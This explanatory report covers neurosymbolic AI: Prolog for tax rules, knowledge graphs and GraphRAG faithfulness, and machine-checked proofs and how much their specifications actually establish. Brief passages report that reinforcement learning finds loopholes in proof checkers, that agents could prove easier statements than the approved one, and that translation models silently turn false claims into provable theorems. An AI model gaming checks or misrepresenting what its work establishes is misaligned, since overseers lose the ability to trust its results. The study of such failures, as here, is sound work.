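|---|---|---|---|---|
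| Yes or no, involving amounts | Direct answer | 93.2% | 83.4% | 78.1% |
| Yes or no, involving amounts | Prolog | 94.1% | 93.5% | 92.2% |
| Amount of tax owed | Direct answer | 58.3% | 56.1% | 49.6% |
| Amount of tax owed | Prolog | 82.9% | 79.5% | 79.8% |

Scores fell most for direct answers to the yes-or-no questions, while Prolog's scores barely changed. When the cases also changed, part of the drop may have come from the false statements in those versions, which were within about 5% of the right amount and so harder to reject. On the amount owed, changing the law alone lowered both methods' scores by only two or three points.

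The test also gave the Prolog programs an advantage, because the researchers had already updated the formal rules and checked the changes. A real tax office would have to make those updates itself, and the test does not measure the mistakes it might make. To find such mistakes, the office can rerun old cases, as with the leave rule, and check whether the amendment explains every result that changed.

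## Knowledge graphs as a record of facts and sources

A solver needs both the rules in a statute or guideline and facts about people, products and events as premises. Most organisations keep these facts in many separate documents. A knowledge graph brings them together as entities joined by named relations. Each entity has a type, such as person, team or city. Two entities and the relation between them form a triple, such as `(dana, worksIn, claims_leeds)`.

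An ontology defines which types exist and which relations may join them. It might allow `worksIn` only between a person and a team, and allow each team only one manager. A program can then reject a triple that uses `worksIn` to link a city to a team, but not one that puts Dana in the wrong team.

Each triple can include a pointer to the passage it came from, and a system can display a chain of triples as support for an answer. In many systems the answer does not depend on this chain, even though it looks like a record of how the answer was derived.

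### A two-hop question, from documents to answer

Suppose someone asks who manages the team Dana works in. No single document contains the answer, so the system has to join two facts, or make two "hops" through the graph. It has three passages to work from:

| Source | Passage | Triple |
|---|---|---|
| Staff list, line 14 | "Dana, Claims Team (Leeds)" | dana, worksIn, claims_leeds |
| Organisation chart, page 3 | "Leeds Claims: Priya, manager" | claims_leeds, managedBy, priya |
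| Newsletter, page 2 | "Omar manages the Claims Team in Bristol" | claims_bristol, managedBy, omar |

1. A language model extracts the triples. An inspector sees each triple next to its passage and can compare them.
2. The system merges duplicates. It has to recognise that "Claims Team (Leeds)" and "Leeds Claims" are the same team and that the Bristol team is a different one. An inspector sees the names that the system has attached to each entity.
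3. A model turns the question into a query, here in SPARQL, the standard query language for graphs of triples. An inspector can check that the query matches the question.

```
SELECT ?manager WHERE {
  :dana  :worksIn    ?team .
  ?team  :managedBy  ?manager .
}
```

4. The database looks for values that satisfy both lines and finds `claims_leeds` and `priya`. An inspector sees the path from Dana to the Leeds team to Priya, with a passage for each hop.
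5. A model words the result: "Priya manages Dana's team." An inspector can compare the sentence with the query result.

Even the last step, turning triples into sentences, can introduce errors. In *OMNIA* (2026), a model converted 500 triples, some of them false, into sentences and changed the meaning of 38. It changed none when the prompt told it to express each triple as written, whether or not the triple was valid.

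Some systems have a model propose a path through the graph instead of writing a query. *Reward on Path* (2026) gives the example question "Who were Demeter's siblings?" One version of the model went from Demeter to her parents and then to their children, and found Hera, Poseidon, Hestia, Hades and Zeus. A version trained to prefer better paths used the graph's sibling relation and found only Zeus. *Reward on Path* calls the route through the parents spurious, although all five are Demeter's siblings in Greek myth. For other people, that route could also return half-siblings. Someone inspecting a path therefore has to judge whether it fits the question and whether the graph is missing any facts along it.

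### How one wrong merge produces a wrong answer

Now suppose that the system treats the two claims teams as one entity and that the model missed the line about Priya. The same query returns Omar:

```
dana  --worksIn-->  claims_team  --managedBy-->  omar
      staff list, line 14        newsletter, page 2
```

The answer is wrong because Omar manages a different team in a different city, even though the query is right, the database ran it correctly, and a real passage supports each hop. The error is in the unstated premise that the two names refer to one team. The graph has no triple or source for that premise. Without the merge, the query would have found no manager, and the system could have abstained.

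If the model had also extracted the line about Priya, the merged team would have had two managers, which would have broken the ontology's limit of one manager per team and exposed the mistake. A missing fact can therefore hide a wrong merge. A system can let an inspector find such errors by storing every merge as a separate entry with the original names, the passages they came from and the reason for treating them as the same entity.

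Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, show how much it matters to merge entities correctly. They built a graph by asking GPT-5.1 for facts about one person, then about each new entity it mentioned. When they identified entities by name alone, the graph listed 365 members of the Eurozone. When a model also compared descriptions, the number fell to 30, still above the actual 21. In a smaller graph about ancient Babylon, identifying entities by name also merged Paris the city with Paris the Trojan prince.

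Hu and colleagues checked merges by hand and found that 98 of 100 between identical names were correct, but only 91 of 100 between different names. If a path depends on two merges between different names and errors are independent, both merges are correct about 83% of the time.

A system can use neighbouring records to undo some wrong merges. *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (2026) reports that this corrected about 12% of a model's early false matches between film records. Merging too cautiously leaves duplicate nodes for the same entity. *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) notes that models often create such duplicates by giving one entity different identifiers. If the Leeds team had two nodes, the path from Dana to Priya would break and the query would return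 nothing.

### How accurately models extract facts

Recent models rarely invent facts when they extract triples from a document. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) examined 6,014 extracted triples and found problems in 2.4% of them. The source did not directly state the relation in 1.48% of the triples, 0.65% had no basis in the source, and 0.27% distorted the relation's direction or meaning. The check covered only extracted triples, so it does not show how many facts the model missed.

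*Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 17 medical articles about children's mental well-being. GPT-4.1 scored the triples they produced from 0 to 5, and its scores exactly matched those of human experts in 81% of a sample. GPT-5.4 did best, with 4.83 for accuracy and 4.95 for comprehensiveness. Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 3.98 and 4.28, partly because it sometimes produced malformed output.

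Accurate triples do not necessarily form a useful graph, because a two-hop query cannot cross between disconnected pieces. GPT-5.4's triples contained 10,307 entities but only 6,601 links, so the graph must have been in at least 3,706 pieces, the largest of which held 0.4% of the entities. After Chen and colleagues had the models split compound entities into parts and link specific entities to broader concepts, the largest piece grew to 73.2% of the entities with Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 2.0% with GPT-5.4. More links do not always make a graph better, because some may be spurious.

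Coverage was also poor in *RAG vs. GraphRAG* by Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025). They had GPT-4o-mini build graphs from the documents for two question sets. Only about 65.8% of the answer entities appeared in one graph and 65.5% in the other. A system that relied on the triples alone could not have returned the correct entity for about a third of the answers.

### Answers from a query and answers from a prompt

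In one design, a query over the graph computes the answer, as in Dana's case. In another, which developers often call GraphRAG (graph retrieval-augmented generation), a program retrieves triples and puts them into a language model's prompt, and the model writes the answer. Both designs can display the same path through the graph, but in GraphRAG the model may answer from memory instead of using that path.

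The difference appears when someone changes the graph. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example question "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?"

| Change to the graph | Query over the graph | Model with the graph in its prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | euro | probably "euro" |
| Link from France to the euro removed | no result | may still answer "euro" from memory |
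| Euro replaced with French franc | French franc | may give either answer |

Mättas and colleagues' definition of neurosymbolic systems excludes graphs that only supply text for a prompt. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a program follows links in the graph to choose text passages, and the answering model receives those passages without any triples. A displayed path in such a system would explain why the program chose the passages, but not how the model reached its answer.

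Even when a query's answer depends on a path through the graph, the evidence shown with it can be incomplete. In *OntoKG-EQ*, Nasir, Saeed and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions with SPARQL queries and attaches the supporting observations to each result. Their audit tests whether those observations alone are enough to establish the result. For 2 of 21 findings about company shares, the system had left out trading volumes that the conclusion depended on. After repairs, all 21 passed.

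The audit also covered hospital waiting times in England in August 2026. It found that 91 of 532 healthcare providers met a 92% threshold and 441 did not, which matched the official workbook. One more provider had no usable figure, and the system marked it as unavailable instead of counting it as zero.

### What happens when researchers change the path

Pham and colleagues tested prompt-based systems on 4,028 multiple-choice questions. They kept each question and its four options the same but changed the graph. One option was always "insufficient information". When the system retrieved facts for every question, it scored as follows:

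| State of the graph | Correct response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | the real answer | 60.9% |
| A necessary link removed | insufficient information | 54.6% |
| Plausible but irrelevant entities added | the real answer | 59.3% |
| Answer replaced with another entity | the replacement | 42.4% |

A correct query would always have returned what was in the graph. The model chose the graph's answer much less often when the researchers had replaced the real answer with another, which suggests that it partly relied on memory. The result for missing links may be too favourable, because about 99% of those graphs contained an "unknown" entity, which was a clue that a link was missing.

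In a separate comparison, pointing the model to the most relevant facts raised accuracy from 62.8% to 69.0% on intact graphs but lowered it from 55.4% to 47.4% on graphs missing a necessary link, because the remaining facts were still relevant but no longer enough for an answer. Pham and colleagues then added a component that abstains when it classifies the whole graph as insufficient. This raised accuracy on the incomplete graphs to 67.9%, but the component also abstained on some graphs that contained the answer.

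Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, replaced the whole set of facts with facts from an unrelated question. The test covered 125 questions and six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores measure the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the correct answer, from 0 to 1:

| Facts in the prompt | Model told to use only those facts | Model free to use its own knowledge |
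|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

Scores are comparable only within a column, because the prompts produced answers in different formats. The wording also varied slightly within the last column. When the models were given the wrong facts but could use their own knowledge, they scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest. The answers that were still correct therefore came almost entirely from memory, and a graph path shown beside them would not have explained how the models reached them.

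The instruction to use only the supplied facts removed nearly all of these answers. The instruction is therefore useful for an audit, although it does not prove that a particular path led to a particular answer. Canedo also kept the answer path and replaced the facts around it. Scores changed by only 0.003, so the path accounted for almost all of the graph's value.

Older systems raised similar doubts. They could highlight the parts of a knowledge graph they had supposedly relied on, but Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, greatly altered the meaning and structure of the graphs without reducing the models' accuracy.

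A system can run such a test for each answer. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) removes individual entities, links or longer parts of the path, asks the model again, and shows the user the element whose removal changes the answer most often. The test requires another answer from the model for each removal, and it can miss a fact that mattered if another fact leads to the same answer.

An easier method is to have the model label the source of each claim it makes. In *KG-TRACES* (2025), the supplied paths supported 81.0% of the claims that a model had labelled as coming from the graph. The other labels were wrong or unsupported, and even a supported claim could have come from the model's memory.

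These tests could also help evaluate systems still in development. Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* (2026) describes a project that combines neural models for spotting weld defects with a graph of welding rules. If the system finds porosity (small holes) in a weld, it should trace the likely cause to a setting such as travel speed and suggest a change for a welder to check. The team is testing the idea at a Pennsylvania manufacturer and has a second project, on assembly lines, with General Motors. Before engineers rely on the explanations, the team could remove the link between porosity and travel speed from the graph and see whether the recommendation changes.

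### Comparison with plain document retrieval

Plain retrieval splits documents into passages, finds those most similar to the question and gives them to a model. Han and colleagues compared it with several graph methods, using the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write the answers:

| Method | Natural Questions, mostly one hop | HotpotQA, several hops | MultiHop-RAG, several hops |
|---|---|---|---|
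| Plain retrieval | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 |
| Triples and their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| Nearby entities and summaries of related groups | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 |
| Graph used to find passages (HippoRAG2) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 |

The scores are F1 for the first two question sets and accuracy for MultiHop-RAG. No graph method beat plain retrieval on Natural Questions or on NovelQA, a set of questions about novels. The best graph method beat plain retrieval by about three points on each of the multi-hop sets. The methods that used triples alone kept the clearest record of individual facts but were by far the least accurate on every set, largely because the graphs left out so much information.

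Graphs also made some systems less likely to abstain. On the MultiHop-RAG questions whose answers were not in the documents, plain retrieval was right 96.0% of the time and HippoRAG2 85.7%. With a larger answering model, building the graph with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini raised overall accuracy from 71.2% to 75.1% but lowered accuracy on unanswerable questions from 88.7% to 81.1%.

*When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) likewise notes that graph methods often fail to beat plain retrieval. *LinearRAG* (2025) offers one explanation. Graph methods found more of the necessary evidence but also more irrelevant text. Their relevance scores ranged from 36.9% to 54.6%, compared with 62.9% for plain retrieval. In one example, weak links could lead from a question about the effects of climate change to passages about economic policy.

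Some apparent benefits may not come from the graph. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out that judges also rated answers based on summaries made without a graph as more comprehensive and diverse than answers from plain retrieval. Han and colleagues found that such ratings can change, and sometimes reverse, when a language-model judge is given the two answers in the opposite order.

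Poor comparisons can also make a graph look harmful. Canedo at first found that graphs lowered scores on questions with three or four hops, then retracted the result. The models with a graph had been told to use only the supplied facts, while those without one could use their memory. When both groups had the same restriction, the graph helped with questions of up to three hops. The result for four hops, based on only 12 questions, was inconclusive.

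### What it costs to build and refresh a graph

Han and colleagues measured how long three methods took on MultiHop-RAG:

| Method | Building the index | Retrieval for the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 2 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Triples | 2 hours 8 minutes | 4 hours 1 minute |
| Nearby entities and group summaries | 1 hour 33 minutes | 21 minutes |

The computation needed to build a graph can be spread across many questions, but some graph methods also need more computation for each question. On a test of memory for long conversations, HippoRAG2 used 17.4 million tokens, compared with 4.9 million for plain retrieval. It used 11.3 million of those tokens for retrieval, because it calls a language model each time it searches the graph. Its overall score was 0.525, compared with 0.511 for plain retrieval.

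Hu and colleagues' much larger graph has 38.4 million triples. It cost $6,992 in model fees, or about 18 cents per thousand triples, and took 70 days to build. In a sample of 200 triples, people judged 94.5% true and 2.0% false. If that false share holds for the whole graph, it contains roughly 770,000 false triples. Checking every triple by hand would cost far more than building the graph.

Refreshing a document-based graph can be much faster than rebuilding it. If 5% of the documents change and extraction time is proportional to the number of documents, the triples method above would take about six minutes to repeat the extraction instead of two hours. The system can use source pointers to find the triples it needs to replace. If Dana moves to another team, for example, it can remove every triple that came from the old staff list. It also has to recheck merges that relied on the list, because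 the list may have been the only evidence that two names refer to the same team.

Hu and colleagues' graph has no such pointers, because its facts came from a model's memory instead of documents. They say updating it would require either rerunning the process with a newer model or adding a way to find outdated facts.

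## Machine-checked proofs and the specifications they depend on

Facts in a knowledge graph go out of date and need repeated checking. Mathematical theorems and compiled programs are more stable, so people can build much longer chains of reasoning about them. In 2026, language models wrote proofs that run to millions of lines. No one could read a proof that long, but no one needs to, because a small program checks every step. People still have to read the statement being proved and the definitions and assumptions behind it.

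### How a kernel checks a proof

Proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq, are programs in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in one formal language. The following lines adapt an example by Lean's chief architect, de Moura, in *Lean* (2026):

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines a number as odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k. The second line contains the statement `odd 3`, with its proof after the `:=`. The proof uses 1 as the value of k, and Lean then checks that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If the proof used 2 instead, Lean would reject it, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

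The check is the same whether a person worked out the 1 or a language model guessed it. Longer proofs often call search procedures that may contain bugs. But whatever those procedures find must be turned into a fully detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

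In the pipelines described so far, a model could introduce a false premise that made the answer wrong. A sound kernel rejects invalid proofs, but it doesn't check whether a definition matches its intended meaning. If someone had defined `odd` with `n = 2 * k`, the kernel would accept a proof that 4 is odd.

The kernel might also have a bug. De Moura quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, is very good at finding such loopholes. Lean can therefore export its proofs for several independently written kernels to check. A false proof would have to exploit a flaw in every kernel that checked it.

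### What remains to be trusted

The trusted base of a machine-checked result is everything that must be correct, but is not itself proved, for the result to establish what it is supposed to. It is smallest in pure mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in September 2026. Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof is 129 pages long, and experts needed months to verify it.

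The theorem itself fits in two lines of Lean:

```
theorem fermat (a b c n : Nat) (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c > 0)
    (hn : n > 2) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

An expert has to confirm that the final statement is Fermat's claim, that `Nat` and `^` have their usual meanings, and that the proof relies on no unusual axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof). The intermediate theorems could have misleading names or odd definitions without affecting the result, because the final statement doesn't mention them. Anyone who wanted to reuse one elsewhere would have to read it first.

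Few theorems are this easy to read, because most statements in modern mathematics rest on long chains of definitions and, as Feng and colleagues point out, on conventions that the text leaves unstated. Lean also has its own conventions. For natural numbers, which cannot be negative, it defines 5 − 12 as 0. A formula that subtracts twelve from an employee's months of service would therefore give 0 both for someone with five months and for someone who qualified today, at twelve months.

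Proofs about software need more trust, because they also depend on how the program gets into the proof assistant:

| Subject of the proof | What people trust besides the kernel, the statement and the axioms |
|---|---|
| A theorem about whole numbers | Nothing more |
| Source code that a fixed program translated | The translation program, the compiler and the hardware |
| Source code that a language model rewrote | The model's rewriting, the compiler and the hardware |
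| A compiled program | A formal model of the processor and operating system, and the hardware |

The Ethereum Foundation lists what readers have to trust in a result about SP1, software that can prove it ran another program correctly. The list contains a formal description of the RISC-V processor, two programs that convert code and descriptions into Lean, the theorem statements, and any axioms or hypotheses. The cryptography company Axiom likewise has people review its translated code and specifications, and says that checking the proofs then requires no human experts. Axiom's trusted base includes a comparator, a program that checks that a submitted proof establishes the approved statement and not a similar one.

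Having a language model rewrite the code is the riskiest of these methods. *The proof is in the spec*, by Tolmach and Klaus of the company Runtime Verification (2026), describes a test in which researchers asked Claude to model etcd, a database that keeps copies on several machines in agreement. Claude essentially returned the published description of the underlying protocol. This description passed every check of its form but had little to do with etcd's code. Descriptions written by leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real program.

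A faulty formal model of a program can still help engineers find bugs, because they can check each suspected bug in the real code. Tolmach and Klaus describe a programmer at Anthropic who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's programs in Lean and obtained 16 sets of fixes. But if no one has checked the model against the code, a proof that the model has no bugs doesn't show that the program has none.

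### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Software developers often test programs by fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project fuzzes open-source libraries. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library.

A proof can cover every possible input, whereas fuzzing can test only a tiny fraction of them. There are about 1.2 × 10^24 inputs of just ten bytes, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about 38 billion years to run them all.

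In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented machine-checked proofs, produced with the company Theorem, for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that software converted the existing fuzzing tests into formal specifications. Claude then wrote the proofs in Rocq. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof concerns whether the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

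The proofs total about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 per instruction. While trying to prove that programs were safe, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. One bug, in the XML-reading library libexpat, could make a program write past the end of its allotted memory. Some of the others were logic errors.

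The guarantee has three main limits. It covers only inputs under 64 MB, only what the chosen entry points do, and only execution on a formal model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most servers and phones use other processors, for which the compiler produces different instructions. Many bugs are in the source code, so a proof for RISC-V makes a crash on those machines less likely, but it doesn't rule one out.

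"No crash" is also a weak property, since a library that read every XML file as an empty document would satisfy it. Its advantage is that people can review it once and apply it to all the libraries, whereas correct output would need a separate specification for each one. Anthropic specified correct output in one case, proving that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard.

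*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers everything a compiled Linux program does on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs and servers. Leip works with compiled programs because nobody then has to assume that the compiler is free of bugs, and because the same method works for programs written in any language.

### AlphaProof Code and the Signal messenger

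In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs of a more demanding kind of property. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, examined `libsignal`, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. They worked with its compiled code for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm processors found in most phones. The proofs establish four properties:

- **Handshake secrecy:** an outsider can't learn the key that two people agree on when they start a conversation.
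- **Authentication:** each person is really communicating with the other.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the two devices have exchanged new keys.

An AI agent wrote the specifications in Lean under human guidance. Other agents then worked on the proofs without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification, so an agent couldn't succeed by proving an easier statement.

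The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the formal description of the processor. At one minute per line, reading the proofs would take more than fifty working years, while reading the trusted part would take about eleven weeks. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) mentions only "over three million lines" of proof, but the trusted part is less than 1% of the total by either count.

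Eleven weeks is still a lot of careful reading, and different parts need different checks. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running a formal model and the original on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. An engineer could test the processor description this way against a real chip. The definition of secrecy has no such test, so cryptographers have to read and judge it.

The result covers only part of Signal's security. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the compiled program was a small one built around the library for one-to-one sessions and messages, and that it doesn't include all of `libsignal`. A bug in the app's screens or in the phone's operating system could still expose messages. Proofs about encryption also usually assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. If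 a processor description omits how long each instruction takes, a proof based on it can't rule out attacks that measure timing.

### What proofs cost to write

Proofs about real software used to take experts years. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of C whose developers proved that it does exactly what its specification requires. De Moura's slides from April 2026 list several faster projects. AWS proved a key property of the program that validates Cedar rules in 18 person-days. In 27 working days, the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used an AI assistant to write 39,000 lines about a safety check in the programming language Move. In an experiment by de Moura, ten AI agents built a small programming language with 52 proved theorems in a weekend, and he edited none of the code.

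Failed attempts can account for most of the cost of finding proofs. The Decoder reports that AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system that works in Lean, solved nine of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. If each attempt cost $300 whether or not it succeeded, each solved problem would cost about $11,800. Software that already works is a better candidate for automated proof, because most of the statements to be proved about it should be true and therefore have proofs.

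Making proofs easier to produce does little to reduce the work of reading formal statements. De Moura expects AI to write proofs and even draft specifications, but would still have people read the formal statement and confirm that it matches what they meant.

### Four proved theorems about a faulty program

A kernel can correctly accept a proof that gives people false confidence. Suppose an employer's program for study leave approves everyone, regardless of service or warnings. The kernel would still accept proofs of all four theorems below, which appear here without their proofs:

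```
structure Employee where
  months  : Nat
  warning : Bool

def mayTake (e : Employee) : Bool := true

-- 1. A requirement left out
theorem grants (e : Employee) (h1 : e.months ≥ 12) (h2 : e.warning = false) :
    mayTake e = true

-- 2. Conditions that never hold together
theorem refuses (e : Employee) (h1 : e.months ≥ 12) (h2 : e.months < 12) :
    mayTake e = false

-- 3. A misleading definition
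def Entitled (e : Employee) : Prop := e.months ≥ 0
theorem onlyEntitled (e : Employee) : mayTake e = true → Entitled e

-- 4. An added axiom
axiom serviceChecked (e : Employee) : mayTake e = true → e.months ≥ 12
theorem onlyLongService (e : Employee) : mayTake e = true → e.months ≥ 12
```

`grants` is true, but it covers only employees who should get leave. `refuses` applies only to employees with both at least twelve months of service and fewer than twelve, so it covers no one, though it looks like it covers employees who should not get leave. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous, because it is true only because no case meets its conditions. `onlyEntitled` uses a definition of "entitled" that includes every employee, though it sounds like the rule in the handbook.

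The last theorem states what the employer wants to know about length of service, but its proof just repeats the axiom. The axiom is false and contradicts the program's definition, because the program also approves employees with no service. Lean could therefore use the axiom and the definition together to prove anything.

Without the axiom, a complete specification would have exposed the program:

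```
theorem correct (e : Employee) :
    mayTake e = true ↔ e.months ≥ 12 ∧ e.warning = false
```

The `↔` requires the program to approve the right employees and no others. No proof exists, because an employee with three months of service is a counterexample. Each of the four faults calls for a different check:

| Fault | Check | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement left out | Replace the program with one that is obviously wrong and see whether the theorem still holds | `grants` holds for a program that approves everyone |
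| Conditions that never hold together | Ask for one case that satisfies all of them, or try to prove that there is none | No employee satisfies the conditions of `refuses` |
| Misleading definition | Apply the definition to cases that should fail | An employee with three months counts as entitled |
| Added axiom | Use Lean's command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom behind a theorem | The list includes `serviceChecked` |

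Software can run the last check automatically by comparing the list with Lean's three standard axioms. The other checks require someone who knows what the program is supposed to do.

Specifications for real programs leave things out too. De Moura describes an AI conversion of zlib to Lean, with a proof that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. That theorem would also hold for a pair of programs that simply returned their input unchanged. The converted program did pass zlib's test suite, which provides evidence beyond the theorem.

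### Verified programs with almost nothing proved about them

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how much a verifier's approval establishes. They used Dafny, in which a programmer can attach a postcondition to a piece of code, meaning a statement that must be true of its result. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote programs for three sets of exercises, using the prompt of an earlier system. The second and third figures in each row are shares of the programs that Dafny accepted:

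| Exercises | Accepted by Dafny | Had any postcondition | Postcondition used the separate specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

For about nine in ten accepted programs, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but nothing about whether the program's result was right. Most of the HumanEval programs were right, but the evidence for that came from the basic tests, which 92.6% of all attempts passed, rather than from the proofs.

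Vempaty and colleagues blame the way researchers report such results rather than the earlier system, whose prompt never asked for postconditions. The last column is also a rough measure, because it omits useful postconditions written directly into the code but counts those that refer to a specification that is always true.

Their own system rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust programming exercises, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on a second set. Possible causes include weak specifications and errors in the translation to Rust, in the way the components were combined, or in the tests themselves. The study didn't establish which causes were most common.

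A stricter check turns the specification into a program and runs it on both right and wrong outputs. If a specification for "find the largest number" requires only a result of zero or more, it accepts 0 as the answer for 5, 3 and 7. Vempaty and colleagues applied this check and three others to 1,316 programs that had already passed both the verifier and the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed all four.

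### False claims that become provable theorems

In mathematics, a language model often translates the theorem statement as well as writing the proof. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the danger with a standard theorem, that a continuous function on a compact set K, such as a closed interval, reaches a maximum somewhere in K. The faithful version and a faulty one differ only in the order of two phrases:

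```
Faithful   ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
Faulty     ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

In the faithful version, a single point x has a value at least as high as the value at every other point. The faulty version with the phrases reversed allows a different x for each y, so it is trivially true because choosing x = y always works. Another faulty version omits the requirement that K contain at least one point. That version is false, so an attempt to prove it will fail and may alert someone to the mistake. The version with the phrases reversed is easy to prove, so trying to prove it doesn't reveal the mistake.

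*FaithformBench* (2026) uses provability to detect mistranslations without human reviewers. It alters correct steps from mathematical solutions to make them false. A faithful translation of a false claim has no proof, so if the translated claim is provable, the translation must have changed its meaning, which the paper calls silent correction. The test gives only a minimum rate of mistranslation, because it misses any mistranslation that isn't provable.

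One altered step claimed that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. Tolmach and Klaus reproduce the translation by Kimina, a model trained for this task:

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

Kimina had declared x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. The theorem is therefore vacuous, like `refuses`, and the false claim becomes provable. The benchmark has 12,784 steps, and its creators tested eight systems on them. All the models trained specially for translation had high rates of silent correction, while general-purpose models had much lower rates. Tolmach and Klaus add that the problem was worst in the models best at translating correct statements.

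*LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean, shows a similar pattern. Human experts judged 18 of 1,038 translations of correct steps unfaithful (1.7%), compared with 22 of 117 translations of incorrect steps (19%). In 12 cases, Lean wouldn't accept a step because the student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the system corrected the error while revising its translation until it compiled. An average error rate would understate this problem because translations fail most often on incorrect steps, which the checker is meant to catch.

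Harder mathematics produces more errors overall. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent that got 89.5% of its graduate-level statements to compile but translated only 60.5% faithfully. By those figures, about a third of the statements that compiled had the wrong meaning.

### Proving Rust code correct in Lean

Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, report how this work divides between people and AI in practice. They applied proofs to eight pieces of cryptographic code written in Rust, in four steps:

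1. A fixed program, either Aeneas or Hax, translates the Rust code into Lean.
2. People write the specification or take it from a library of cryptographic definitions.
3. People and AI provers write the proof.
4. Lean's kernel checks it.

One function calculates how far a cryptographic protocol should shrink a problem in the current round. It returns the smallest of up to three limits: a fixed maximum, the distance to the final size and, if another input is waiting, the distance to that input. In February 2026, an AI prover called Aleph proved two theorems about this function. The first is that the result never exceeds the fixed maximum. The second is that the result never exceeds the distance to the final size if no other input is waiting. Aleph also found that the first theorem holds without one of the conditions people had expected to use.

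Both properties are necessary, but they don't fully specify the function. Neither theorem covers the third limit. A function that always returned zero would satisfy both, and so would one that always failed, because the theorems apply only when the function returns a result. A complete specification would state that the result equals the smallest limit. Klaus and colleagues proved this stronger kind of statement for another function in the project. The proof, which required human direction, showed that the Rust code gives the same result as the standard mathematical definition.

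The AI provers were reliable on simple arithmetic and on following a program through its branches. People had to find loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a loop repeats, and decide which assumptions to make about outside code. These observations come from only two completed theorems and some informal experiments, and AI provers have improved since. By October, Claude had proved no-crash properties for chosen entry points in compiled libraries, but people still guided the writing of specifications for AlphaProof Code.

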